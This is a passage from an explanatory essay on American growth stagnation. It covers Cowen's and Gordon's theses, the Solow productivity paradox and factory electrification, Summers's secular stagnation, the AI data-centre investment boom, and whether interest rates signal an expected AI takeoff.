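Fitzgerald's figures rule out a standstill but not a slowdown. A gain of 50 percent in thirty years is about 1.4 percent a year, roughly half the rate at which median family income grew before 1973, though the two series measure different things. The choice of measure can greatly change the result. Richard Burkhauser, in EconTalk's *Burkhauser on the Middle Class*, found no growth in median income under one set of assumptions and 36 percent under another that he considered more appropriate. Roberts (2011), in *The Great Stagnation?*, acknowledged that slower growth was easier to defend than stagnation. Cowen thought his case was stronger for the years after 2000 and asked whether Roberts would accept it for at least that period.

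### What GDP counts and what it misses

Cowen suspected that official figures overstated growth. Government consumption, health care and education together exceeded 25 percent of GDP, and he argued that buyers in all three often can't judge or refuse what they are paying for. Statisticians value much government output at its cost, so a useless program adds as much to GDP as a good one with the same budget. He wrote that exports are a better test of value because a foreign customer has no reason to pay for something useless.

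The free internet services that Brynjolfsson and McAfee stressed make GDP understate income instead, because it misses their benefits. Cowen put their value at about 2 percent of income, or possibly 3 or 4 percent. Even 4 percent, spread over fifteen years, would add less than 0.3 percentage points to annual growth. If a tenth of the spending on government, health and education bought nothing, that waste would equal 2.5 percent of GDP, about as much as the missing internet benefits. But waste lowers the true growth rate only if its share of the economy is rising, so Cowen's argument needs evidence that it is.

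Henderson objected that Cowen had looked at the internet from a consumer's point of view and overlooked the businesses that used it to cut costs. That is a fair complaint about the book, but much of the gain from those cuts already appears in GDP and productivity.

### Where Cowen and Gordon parted

Both men thought the country had used up the gains from an earlier set of inventions. Gordon thought gains that large wouldn't recur, and he expected his headwinds to slow growth further. Cowen thought the country was between two general-purpose technologies. In his view, powerful machines running on fossil fuels had already produced most of the growth they could, and people hadn't yet learned to make good use of the next one, the internet.

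Gordon therefore expected slow growth for decades, while Cowen thought the stagnation would end once organizations rebuilt themselves around the internet, which they had so far treated as an add-on. Cowen still warned against impatience. Worth's *Tyler Cowen Doesn’t Believe Tech Is Central Economic Driving Force* records that at a 2011 conference where he debated Brynjolfsson, he told the audience not to "obsess over stuff in the pipeline", since electricity and the car had also taken a long time to bring benefits.

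Cowen thought a new technology could end the stagnation, and that this technology already existed. Gordon didn't rule out new technologies either. Physics Today's *is innovation inevitably slowing down rendering economic growth prospects dismal* quotes him as forecasting only "a decline in the usefulness of future inventions" compared with the great ones of the past.

Cowen doubted that anyone could know this. In *My review of Robert Gordon's Rise and Fall of American Growth* (Marginal Revolution, 2016), he judged Gordon "probably right about the past, but wrong about the future". Few people had foreseen X-rays, lasers or the transistor. Cowen also recalled that in a 2003 essay, which the book doesn't mention, Gordon had predicted productivity growth of about 2.5 percent a year for two decades. Growth after 2007 fell well short of that. Gordon's error is also a reason to treat Cowen's twenty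 years as a guess.

### Intelligent machines without an explosion

Cowen's follow-up, *Average Is Over* (2013), is about how intelligent machines would affect jobs. He expected workers to divide according to whether their skills complemented the machines or competed with them. His model was freestyle chess, in which players may consult computers. Some of the best teams combined strong programs with people who were not grandmasters but knew when to trust which program. Cowen expected perhaps 10 to 15 percent of Americans to become very well off by working with machines, while most others would face flat or falling wages and rely on cheap entertainment and cheaper places to live.

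Cowen forecast a change in who earns what, and nothing close to growth of 30 percent a year. In his account, people remain necessary, and the supply of people who work well with machines limits what the machines can produce. Chess programs later became so strong that a human partner had little to add. Models of an AI takeoff assume that the same thing happens in most other work, including research.

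### Peter Thiel's version

Cowen dedicated *The Great Stagnation* to Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and early investor in Facebook, as he noted in a 2011 Econlib comment. Thiel believed that progress had been fast in "bits" (computers and the internet) and slow in "atoms", such as energy, transport, space travel and medicine. In a 2015 interview with Cowen, *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company* (Conversations with Tyler), he blamed regulation first. He said that starting a software company cost perhaps $100,000, while getting a new drug approved cost around a billion. Failure then discouraged the next generation, and he said no sensible parent would encourage a child to study nuclear engineering.

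The gap between the two prices doesn't measure the effect of regulation alone, since testing a drug on people would be slow and expensive under any rules, and Thiel said there were many causes. But his diagnosis left more room for a recovery than Gordon's, because people can change rules and habits.

Thiel also helped pay for early research on the risks of advanced AI. The Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, listed Thiel's foundation among its largest donors, with gifts of more than $1 million. When OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, it named Thiel among the donors who had together pledged $1 billion.

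Thiel had publicly discussed a takeoff for years. The institute's Singularity Summits were conferences about the possibility that machines would surpass human intelligence and transform the world. At the 2009 summit, Thiel shared a panel with Yudkowsky and said that once he learned of the Singularity, it had seemed natural to join in and "save the world", according to The New Atlantis. In a summit talk that The New Atlantis also reported, he treated stagnation as the reason to want a takeoff, suggesting that the most dangerous scenario might be a Singularity that took too long to arrive. He argued that lenders and borrowers had counted on a richer future, and that the financial crisis came when technology failed to deliver it.

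Cowen came to the 2011 summit to debate his book with Michael Vassar of the Singularity Institute, as he announced in Marginal Revolution's *Singularity Summit* (2011). His thesis and Thiel's both described the previous forty years, so neither ruled out a later takeoff. Thiel's money and Cowen's attendance are evidence of interest, but not of a belief that a takeoff was close. Thiel told Cowen in 2015 that AI "feels slightly overhyped". He also rejected the futurist Ray Kurzweil's charts of ever-faster progress because they implied that people could sit back and wait for it.

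### "We are not there yet"

In November 2020, nine years into his twenty-year forecast, Cowen shared a list of recent breakthroughs that included an mRNA vaccine, SpaceX's rockets and GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. "We are not there yet," he wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Is the Great Stagnation over?* (2020), but his prediction was "no longer looking so absurd". A month later, in Marginal Revolution's *What might an end to the Great Stagnation consist of?* (2020), he judged the stagnation almost certainly over in biomedicine and less clearly so in other fields. AI was one item among many, and he gave it much more prominence only after 2023.

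Cowen proposed TFP as a quick test and thought it might grow by 5 percent or more in 2021. According to Torenberg's *Escaping the Great Stagnation*, it grew 3.2 percent in private nonfarm business, the fastest since 1983. But the economy was recovering from pandemic shutdowns that year, and Cowen had warned that even several strong years wouldn't prove a lasting change.

By the spring of 2021 Cowen was more confident, and told a panel at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that the stagnation was probably ending, Pethokoukis reports in *Tyler Cowen on the end of the Great Stagnation*. But Cowen expected many of the new inventions to add little to GDP per person. Vaccines save many people who have retired, and solar panels prevent a disaster without making a household feel richer.

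Both points are reasonable, but they weaken the test Cowen had used ten years earlier. In 2011 he told Roberts that when growth is real, "it shows up in all of the standard numbers", and gave 1995–98 as the model example. If a great wave of invention can be largely missing from those numbers, slow income growth after 1973 is weaker evidence that invention had slowed.

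## Why were computers missing from the productivity statistics?

Gordon and Cowen both relied on productivity figures in which computers had hardly registered. Economists had argued about the reason since July 12, 1987, when the *New York Times* Book Review printed *We'd Better Watch Out* (Solow 1987), Robert Solow's short review of *Manufacturing Matters* by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman. Cohen and Zysman argued that the United States couldn't live on services alone. They also believed that programmable automation had revolutionized manufacturing and that American industry had failed to take advantage of it, but they wrote that they didn't need to show any break in productivity growth.

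Robert Solow observed that everyone felt a technological revolution had taken place, yet productivity growth had slowed everywhere, even in Japan. "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," he wrote. He gave no figures or explanation for this observation, which became known as the Solow paradox.

The paradox combines two puzzles: why American productivity growth slowed after the early 1970s, and why so much spending on computers didn't make up the difference. Some answers to the puzzle about computers leave the slowdown unexplained.

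Erik Brynjolfsson's 1993 review, *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology*, sorted the possible answers into four groups. The statistics might miss the gains, firms might need years to learn to use computers, one firm's gain might be another's loss, or managers might be buying computers they didn't need. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, soon offered a simpler answer.

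### Too few computers to matter

In *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, Oliner and Sichel (1994) concluded that people had expected too much of computers. Growth accounting measures an input's contribution to output growth as its growth rate times its share of income. The stock of computers was growing quickly but earned a tiny share of income, so it contributed little to growth.

The first row below uses the American averages for computer hardware in the early 1990s. The other rows are invented to complete the example.

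| Input | Growth, percent a year | Share of income, percent | Contribution to output growth, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware | 17 | 1.4 | 0.24 |
| Other capital | 3 | 30 | 0.90 |
| Hours of work | 1 | 68.6 | 0.69 |

Other capital grows less than a fifth as fast as computers but adds almost four times as much to output growth. For hardware to add a full percentage point at the same income share, its stock would have to grow by about 71 percent a year. Falling prices also hold that income share down. If a firm owns 17 percent more computing power than last year but each unit is worth 15 percent less, the total value of its computers has hardly changed.

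Because the income share can't be observed directly, Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, inferred it from what a computer must earn to be worth buying. In 1997 a personal computer lost about 30 percent of its value a year to depreciation and another 34 percent to falling prices, and investors wanted a return of about 4 percent. So $1,000 worth of computers had to bring in about $680 a year. Even at that rate, hardware's share of income was small because firms owned so little hardware compared with buildings, vehicles and other machines.

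This method assumes that computers earn the same net return as any other asset. If they had earned much more, or had benefited firms that didn't own them, growth accounting would have counted the excess as TFP growth. But TFP had nearly stopped growing. The Stanford economic historian Paul David cited estimates that it grew 1.45 percent a year from 1929 to 1966 and 0.04 percent from 1966 to 1989. He accepted that computers were a small share of capital but pointed out that this couldn't explain the collapse in TFP growth. Oliner and Sichel agreed that their method couldn't explain it.

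### Gains that were missed or competed away

If statisticians overstate inflation, they understate output and productivity. In 1996 a commission led by the economist Michael Boskin found that the consumer price index overstated the yearly rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, tested whether an error of that size could account for the slowdown. He added the full 1.1 points to growth after 1966 and nothing to growth before, an assumption he considered extremely dubious. TFP growth after 1966 was still only 1.14 percent, compared with 1.45 percent before.

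The errors may have grown as the economy shifted toward trade, finance and other services whose output is hard to measure, but figures from the Harvard economist Zvi Griliches imply that this shift accounted for less than 12 percent of the slowdown in output per hour. Those industries' share of private output rose from about 50 percent in 1947–69 to about 60 percent in 1969–90.

David thought new products were a more likely source of error. Statisticians often add a new product to their price indexes only after its price has fallen steeply, so they miss the early gains. Computers helped firms bring out more varieties, and the number of running shoe styles on sale in the United States rose from 5 in the early 1970s to 285 in the late 1990s. Nobody knew how much the extra styles were worth to buyers, so the error was plausible but there was no reliable estimate of its size.

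One of Brynjolfsson's categories was gains made at a rival's expense. If two banks each spend a million dollars on faster trading computers, the first to buy makes money at the other's expense, but once both have bought, neither has an advantage and both have higher costs. The economy produces nothing extra, even though each purchase made sense for the bank. This would explain how firms could earn high returns on information systems, as Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt reported in 1996, while national productivity barely moved.

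Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) applied the same idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*. Two of AI's most profitable early uses, targeting online advertisements and automated trading, both involve strong rivalry. Productivity gaps between leading and average firms had also widened. But they considered this evidence indirect, because firms can divide gains unequally without wasting enough effort fighting over them to cancel the benefit.

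### How factories switched to electricity

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), David argued that computers had not yet raised productivity because a general-purpose technology does so only after people have rebuilt their workplaces around it, which can take decades. His example was the electrification of American factories, and Brynjolfsson later used the same example to argue against Gordon.

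In a factory of the 1880s, one steam engine or water wheel turned iron or steel shafts that ran the length of each ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks of this system. The shafts turned all day even when few machines were working, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire plant. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if the work required a different order.

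Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in the early 1880s, and an electric motor probably first drove a factory machine in 1883. At first, manufacturers replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. Electricity made it easier to bring power to the building but did not change the work inside.

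From the late 1890s, manufacturers began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. This "group drive" wasted less power, but firms often added the motors to equipment they already had. They could not remove the shafts until they adopted "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. They could then build lighter, single-story factories, place machines in the order of the work, and change one department without stopping the others.

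Electric motors' share of the mechanical power used in American manufacturing rose as follows.

| Year | Share, percent |
|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5 |
| 1899 | about 5 |
| 1904 | about 11 |
| 1919 | just over 50 |
| 1929 | nearly 80 |

David and Wright (2003) argue in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* that the wait was mostly rational. A firm with a sound building and a working steam engine had little reason to scrap them. Electricity was also slow to become cheap. Its real price fell only 1.3 percent a year from 1892 to 1902, but 10 percent a year from 1912 to 1920, as utilities built large power plants and connected their networks. In the 1920s, when investment was strong, many firms built new factories designed for unit drive.

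Manufacturing TFP had grown less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then grew more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. In the data Devine uses, output per unit of capital fell 18 percent between 1909 and 1919, then rose 52 percent over the next decade. One would expect such a rise if firms were getting rid of shafts, belts and heavy buildings.

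David and Wright credit the surge to electricity and higher wages together. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and hourly industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher in real terms than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to use labor more efficiently. The gains were concentrated in manufacturing, where TFP rose 76 percent over the decade, compared with 22 percent in the private economy as a whole.

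### Was the computer like the dynamo?

David compared how far the two technologies had spread. Computers supplied about 0.6 percent of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, 4.9 percent in 1985 and 13.8 percent in 1990. When Solow wrote, computers had spread about as far as electric motors had in factories at the start of the twentieth century, two decades before productivity surged. Firms were also repeating the factories' half measures. Many added personal computers to their mainframes but used them as little more than terminals, without changing how anyone worked.

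The economist Jack Triplett objected that computer prices had fallen so much faster than electricity prices that the timetable of electrification couldn't apply to computers. David replied that the relevant price for a firm is the cost of computing services, including software. Sichel had estimated that this cost fell 7.9 percent a year from 1987 to 1993, compared with 7.0 percent a year for the real price of electric power from 1899 to 1948. Faster chips also helped users less than their speed suggested, because programs kept growing to use the extra capacity.

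David warned that the close match between the histories of electrification and computing might be a coincidence, and that the analogy did not guarantee a surge in productivity. He had shown that a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on TFP growth only after it passes the halfway mark in its diffusion, as happened in factories in the 1920s. By his rough projection, the diffusion of computers was still below 38 percent in 1997, when the American productivity revival had already begun.

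### The revival of 1996–2004

Output per hour grew about 1.6 percent a year in the first half of the 1990s and nearly 2.7 percent a year from 1996 to 1999. Oliner and Sichel applied the method that had led them to play down computers in 1994 to the new figures. This time they found that information technology accounted for about two-thirds of the acceleration. Firms' growing use of computers, software and communications equipment contributed almost half a percentage point, and more efficient production of computers and their chips contributed another quarter point.

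Their conclusion changed because business investment in computers had more than quadrupled since 1995, so a larger stock was growing faster. They had kept essentially the same method, so they can't easily be accused of fitting a theory to the boom. But the result depended on their assumptions. Other economists' estimates of how much computer hardware added to annual output growth in the late 1990s ranged from less than zero to more than 0.8 percentage points. The negative estimate came from Michael Kiley, also at the Federal Reserve, who assumed that installing new computers disrupts a firm's other work. In his model, firms lost more output the faster they invested, and computers would add to growth only after the investment boom ended. Gordon thought that lasting gains had come almost entirely from making computers rather than using them.

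Output per hour grew 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, but only 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2015. Some explanations for Solow's paradox fit both the boom and the slowdown better than others.

Oliner and Sichel's account fits the boom well. It can also fit the slump, because computers add less to growth when their stock grows more slowly, but it doesn't predict when that will happen. The theory that rivals compete the gains away doesn't easily explain the boom, since it implies that productivity should not have risen as more firms bought computers. The mismeasurement theory is open to Gordon's objection about timing, described earlier.

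David's theory fit the boom better than what followed. He had argued for a delayed surge in productivity six years before it came. But in his and Wright's account, the surge of the 1920s began an era of fast growth that lasted into the 1970s, while the computer surge faded after nine years.

### Did the statistics miss the gains after 2004?

Mismeasurement was still a more plausible explanation for this slump than for the one after 1973. Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago tested the idea in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (2016; journal version 2017). He calculated that if productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 rate, American GDP in 2015 would have been about 15 percent higher, a difference of $2.7 trillion, or $8,400 per person. For mismeasurement to explain the slowdown, the statistics would have to omit benefits worth that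 much that hadn't existed in 2004.

Syverson looked for them in four ways.

- **Other countries.** If uncounted digital benefits caused the slowdown, it should have been worse where people used or produced more digital technology. Productivity growth slowed in 29 of the 30 countries he examined, with Spain the exception. The size of the slowdown had no clear relation to the share of households with broadband or to the size of the technology industry.
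- **The value of the internet to users.** Most studies implied that broadband was worth between $17 billion and $132 billion a year more to American households than they paid for it. The highest estimate counted the time people spent online. Syverson valued all leisure at the average after-tax wage, which is generous, and got a gain of $842 billion since 2004, less than a third of the missing output.
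- **The industries responsible.** The real output of computer makers, information companies and computer services, net of what they bought from other industries, grew 64 percent from 2004 to 2015. To supply the missing $2.7 trillion, it would have had to grow nearly fivefold.
- **Wages for free products.** If firms paid workers to make things they gave away, national income should exceed measured output. It did, by an average of 0.4 percent of GDP a year. But the gap opened in 1998, during the boom, and came from unusually high profits rather than wages.

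Syverson did not think any of these tests was decisive on its own. The country comparison uses only about 25 countries, and broadband in 2007 is a crude measure of how much people later gained from their phones. The estimate based on time online is stronger evidence, because it leaves two-thirds of the gap unexplained even under assumptions that favor the mismeasurement explanation.

In a 2016 paper for the Brookings Institution, David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf corrected the official prices of computers and related equipment for quality improvements that statisticians had missed. The corrections raised productivity growth more before 2004 than after, because the United States made more of its own equipment in the earlier period. As a result, the slowdown in output per hour became slightly larger. They also argued that free services such as online search mostly help people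 make better use of their own time. That makes people better off, but it doesn't mean businesses produce more per hour than the statistics show.

These results persuaded many people on both sides. Cowen accepted Syverson's finding in Marginal Revolution's *Productivity slowdown or measurement problem?* (2016), and Syverson later wrote with Brynjolfsson, who had earlier stressed the uncounted benefits of free services. Brookings' *The productivity slump*, a review of the debate, concluded that mismeasurement could explain only a relatively small part of the decline.

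### Why the same boom encouraged both sides

Most economists came to agree that the slump was real, but they still disagreed about what the earlier boom meant. Gordon treated it as a one-time gain and expected slow growth to continue. This view also influenced official forecasts. The Congressional Budget Office cut its ten-year forecast of productivity growth from 1.8 percent a year in 2016 to 1.5 percent in 2017, which implied that GDP a decade later would be almost $600 billion lower.

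Optimists noted the long delay before the boom. Syverson pointed out in 2013 that electricity and the internal combustion engine raised productivity in several waves with slower periods between them, so computers could have a second wave. With Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, he argued that low productivity growth was compatible with high hopes for AI's future effects, since the statistics only measure the past. Firms might even look less productive while they reorganized, an idea the three later developed into the productivity J-curve.

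The record up to 2016 could not settle the dispute, because optimists and skeptics both expected a wait, then a boom, then a slump. They differed only over whether another boom would follow. Optimists could also treat every slow year as part of the delay, and skeptics could call any fast period a one-off. David's factory history suggests a more demanding test, based on what should change before productivity rises. In the 1920s firms tore out the shafts and rearranged the machines, and the industries that electrified most also made the largest gains in output per unit of capital. If delay explains the weak figures for computers or AI, the firms that reorganize their work most thoroughly should become more productive than other firms before the national statistics improve.

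## Was slow growth a shortage of demand rather than of invention?

Gordon, Cowen and the economists who argued about computers asked why the economy's capacity was growing so slowly, while Lawrence Summers asked why Americans weren't using the capacity they already had. He blamed secular stagnation, a lasting shortage of demand in which people want to save more than firms want to invest, even at very low interest rates. Such a shortage can occur even when invention is going well, and some inventions make it worse.

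### Hansen's sick recoveries

Alvin Hansen, a Harvard economist, made the phrase "secular stagnation" known in his presidential address to the American Economic Association in December 1938, after nearly a decade of depression. *Economic Progress and Declining Population Growth* (Hansen, 1939) described "sick recoveries which die in their infancy" and a hard core of unemployment. Households spend only part of their income, so the economy produces less than it could unless firms invest enough to make up the difference.

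In the nineteenth century, growing populations, new territory and new inventions gave firms plenty to invest in. Hansen estimated that population growth accounted for about 60 percent of American capital formation in the second half of that century, since more people needed more houses and utilities. But by the 1930s settlers had filled the frontier, and the country was adding only half as many people as in the 1920s.

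That left invention, so Hansen wanted faster technical progress, and above all new industries that needed as much capital as the railroad or the car had. Even a healthy industry could cause trouble once it stopped growing, because firms would no longer invest in expanding it. He also worried about inventions that let firms produce the same output with less capital.

Hansen relied on forecasts that the population would grow by about 5 million in the 1940s, only a third as much as in the 1920s. It grew by about 19 million. War and then suburban building absorbed enormous amounts of capital, and after 1950 economists used the phrase "secular stagnation" less and less, as Backhouse and Boianovsky show in *Secular stagnation*. The baby boom disproved Hansen's forecast, but it didn't show what would happen when population growth did slow.

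### Summers's speech and the negative natural rate

Summers revived the idea on November 8, 2013, in a short speech at the *IMF Fourteenth Annual Research Conference in Honor of Stanley Fischer*. He said that before the financial crisis, Americans had easy money, reckless lending and inflated house prices, yet inflation stayed subdued and unemployment wasn't remarkably low. The panic was over by late 2009, but four years later the share of adults in work hadn't risen. He compared the crisis to a long power failure, after which one would expect factories to make up for lost production.

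Both facts would make sense if the natural rate of interest, which is the real rate needed for full employment, had fallen to minus 2 or minus 3 percent in the middle of the 2000s. The real rate is the stated, or nominal, rate minus expected inflation. Central banks can't push nominal rates far below zero, because people would hold cash instead, so they may be unable to bring the real rate down to a negative natural rate.

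The table shows how much people and firms in an invented economy would want to save and invest at full employment, when output would be 100.

| Real interest rate, percent | Desired saving | Desired investment | Excess saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 16.5 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 20 | 17 | 3 |
| −1 | 19 | 17.5 | 1.5 |
| −2 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The natural rate here is minus 2 percent. If people expect inflation of 1 percent and the nominal rate can't go below zero, the real rate can't fall below minus 1 percent. At that rate, people want to save 1.5 more than firms want to invest. That much output goes unsold, so firms cut production and jobs, and people save less as their incomes fall. If they save 0.3 less for each unit of lost income, output has to fall from 100 to 95 before saving matches investment.

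The slump can also make itself worse by lowering expected inflation. If expected inflation falls to zero, the lowest possible real rate rises to zero and the shortfall doubles to 10. With expected inflation of 2 percent, the central bank could reach the natural rate and there would be no shortfall.

### A model in which the shortage can last

In most earlier models, the patience of a household that never dies fixed the long-run interest rate, so a negative natural rate had to be temporary. Eggertsson, Mehrotra and Robbins (2017), in *A Model of Secular Stagnation*, replaced that household with generations that age. The young borrow, the middle-aged repay their debts and save for retirement, and the old spend their savings. If only the middle-aged earn income, the real interest rate *r* over one generation settles where

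1 + *r* = [(1 + *β*)/*β*] × (1 + *g*)*D*/(*Y* − *D*)

Here *Y* is income in middle age, *D* is the most that lenders let a young person owe, *g* is population growth per generation, and *β* measures patience. If *β* is 1, *D* is a third of *Y* and the population is constant, *r* is zero. If each generation is instead 10 percent smaller than the last, there are fewer borrowers for every saver and *r* falls to minus 10 percent, or about minus 0.5 percent a year over twenty years. Nothing in the model raises it again. The economists then add the assumption that employers are reluctant to cut wages. In that version, a central bank that keeps inflation too low leaves people permanently out of work.

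A more detailed version, with 56 age groups, estimated the American natural rate in 2015 at between about minus 1.5 and minus 2.2 percent. It also reproduced the fall of about 4 percentage points in the real interest rate since 1970. The effects below are for each change on its own, and don't add up exactly because the changes interact.

| Change, 1970–2015 | Effect on the real interest rate, percentage points |
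|---|---|
| Longer lives | −1.92 |
| Slower productivity growth | −1.90 |
| Lower fertility | −1.84 |
| Smaller share of income going to labor | −0.50 |
| Cheaper investment goods | −0.44 |
| Changes in consumer borrowing limits | +0.13 |
| More government debt | +2.11 |

### How this differs from Gordon's thesis

Slower productivity growth lowers the rate in this model, but the rate would still have fallen by roughly 2 points without it. In a speech to business economists in February 2014, Summers took "no stand" on whether technological progress had slowed. Output was then about 10 percent below what forecasters in 2007 had expected for 2014, and half of that gap reflected cuts to their estimates of what the economy could produce. Weaker investment accounted for the largest part of those cuts, a smaller supply of labor for slightly less, and slower TFP growth for the least. Summers concluded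 that a lack of demand had created a lack of supply.

Summers also thought some technical progress made the shortage of demand worse. The messaging service WhatsApp was worth more than Sony but had needed almost no capital investment. Firms could also equip themselves with less borrowing because the relative price of capital goods had fallen, by about 20 percent since 1980 according to Cochrane (2014) in *Summers on stagnation*. Optimists cited cheap computers and start-ups as evidence against Gordon, but Summers thought they helped explain why investment was too low to absorb savings.

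The two diagnoses call for different policies. Extra government spending mostly raises prices if invention is the constraint, but puts idle people to work if demand is. Summers, who blamed weak demand, wanted the government to borrow at low interest rates to rebuild infrastructure such as Kennedy Airport.

If the productivity slowdown began around 2004, weak demand can't have started it. Summers himself described growth and employment from 2002 to 2007 as satisfactory, though he thought they depended on a housing bubble. Weak investment after 2008 could still have prolonged the slowdown.

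### A saving glut or a debt hangover?

*A brief history of secular stagnation* (Boianovsky, 2015) notes that Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve until 2014, rejected the idea, while his successor, Janet Yellen, and Christine Lagarde of the IMF took it seriously. Bernanke had argued since 2005 that a global saving glut was holding interest rates down, as China and the oil exporters saved more than they invested at home and bought American bonds. He also doubted that the natural rate could stay negative for long. If it did, he wrote in 2015, borrowing an example from Paul Samuelson, it would be profitable to level the Rocky Mountains to save the fuel that trains and cars burn climbing them. He also argued that investors could invest abroad if returns were poor in America.

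The mountain example assumes a riskless project that can borrow for decades at the government's interest rate, but real investors face risk and taxes. Investing abroad helped little while rates in Japan and much of Europe were also near zero. Summers had already listed foreign purchases of US Treasury bonds as one of his six causes, so the dispute was partly over how long those purchases would last, since governments can end them much faster than population ageing can reverse.

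Kenneth Rogoff of Harvard blamed a "debt supercycle". He argued that households and banks had borrowed too much, and that growth would stay weak for perhaps a decade while they repaid, then recover. The Eggertsson model shows why repayment might not be enough. In the example with a constant population, suppose lenders cut the borrowing limit from a third of middle-aged income to 30 percent. The interest rate, measured over a generation, falls to minus 10 percent. When the young who borrowed less reach middle age, they have less to repay and more to save, so the rate falls further, to minus 14 percent.

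By 2019 American unemployment had fallen to 3.5 percent, about when Rogoff's account would have predicted a recovery. He was right that jobs would return. But real interest rates were still close to zero, and the federal deficit exceeded 4 percent of GDP, which was unusually large for a boom. Summers could point to both as signs that the economy still needed a lot of support.

### What inflation did to the thesis

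The pandemic brought the large public spending that Summers had once recommended, though in early 2021 he warned that the latest package was far too big. Consumer prices rose 9.1 percent in the year to June 2022. The Federal Reserve raised its interest rate from near zero to more than 5 percent.

The inflation alone doesn't refute secular stagnation, because the theory says large enough deficits should end a shortage of demand, and broken supply chains and war also pushed prices up. The low unemployment that persisted after interest rates rose is harder to reconcile with the theory. By late 2023 the real policy rate was around 2 percent, yet unemployment remained below 4 percent. If the natural rate had still been minus 2 percent, a real rate that high should have caused a deep slump.

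Summers concluded that the period of very low rates was over, citing higher public debt and new spending on defense and green energy. Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the IMF, publicly disagreed in early 2023. He expected real rates to fall back once central banks had brought inflation under control, because populations were still aging and people still wanted safe investments for their savings.

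So far the evidence favors Summers's revised view but doesn't clearly support his reasons for it. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* that many estimates of the natural rate have risen by roughly 1 percentage point since 2020. They added up the changes in four such estimates during the three days around each of 52 pieces of budget news, and found that these changes accounted for only about a fifth of the rise. The changes around Federal Reserve meetings accounted for none of it, and the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points around AI model releases. The method misses anything investors learned gradually, such as how much technology companies were spending.

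### The AI investment boom

In 2014 Summers described Apple and Google as having more cash than they knew what to do with. AI has since given technology companies a reason to invest heavily. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, and that forecasters expected about double that in 2026. This is the kind of capital-intensive industry Hansen hoped for. In the invented economy, if firms want to invest 3 more at every interest rate, the natural rate rises from minus 2 percent to zero and the shortage of demand disappears.

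Spending on data centers has raised American demand by less than its size would suggest. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building them had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent. Most of the money goes to imports, which create demand in the countries that make the equipment. Including the accompanying stock market boom, he put the gain at about 0.6 percent.

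Slow Boring's *The AI boom is propping up the whole economy* (2025) repeats a much bigger figure from Furman, that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for over 90 percent of growth in the first half of 2025. That figure doesn't subtract imported equipment, and some of the workers and money would have been employed elsewhere. Imports matter less to the natural rate of interest than to American GDP, because savers somewhere must still finance the data centers.

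Federal Reserve officials disagree about how AI will affect interest rates. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, argues that AI raises the natural rate of interest because firms need capital and because households save less when they expect higher wages. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, and Stephen Miran, a former governor, expect AI to hold down costs and inflation, which would leave room for lower rates.

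Timing helps explain the disagreement, since firms have to build data centers before AI can make other goods cheaper. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, found that AI demand had been pushing prices up for two years and that the higher costs were reaching consumer electronics. Barr's argument fits this phase better. Warsh's could fit a later phase, but people who expected to become much richer might still spend more before their gains arrived. If firms stop expanding their data centers, the problem Hansen saw in mature industries returns.

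### Would an expected takeoff show up in interest rates?

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish turned Barr's point about households into a test of whether investors expected a takeoff. In a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, they started from a standard equation for the real interest rate:

*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

Here *g* is the expected growth of consumption, *ρ* is how heavily people discount the future, including the chance of dying, and *σ* is how strongly they prefer to spread consumption evenly over time. People who expect to be much richer later have little reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them higher interest. With *ρ* at 1 percent and *σ* at 1, raising expected growth from 2 to 30 percent raises the real interest rate from 3 to 31 percent. The rate would also rise if people expected AI to kill everyone, since nobody would live to spend their savings.

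At the end of 2022 the 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6 percent. The three economists estimated what it would be under a takeoff forecast, using Ajeya Cotra's probabilities for the arrival of transformative AI, which start at 2 percent a year and rise to 4 percent. They assumed a 15 percent chance that it would cause extinction and an 85 percent chance that it would bring growth of 30 percent a year. Their model gave a 30-year real rate of 5.9 percent, compared with 2.8 percent without AI. An even chance of transformative AI by 2032 would have added 6.5 points, and an even chance by 2027 would have added 13. The economists concluded that either investors thought a takeoff was unlikely to come soon, or bonds were badly mispriced and anyone who knew better could make a fortune.

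They preferred bonds to share prices because AI could raise or lower share prices. Faster growth raises future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today. An academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), adds evidence that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates, drawn from inflation-linked bonds and from forecasts for 89 countries. None of that evidence comes from an economy growing at close to 30 percent.

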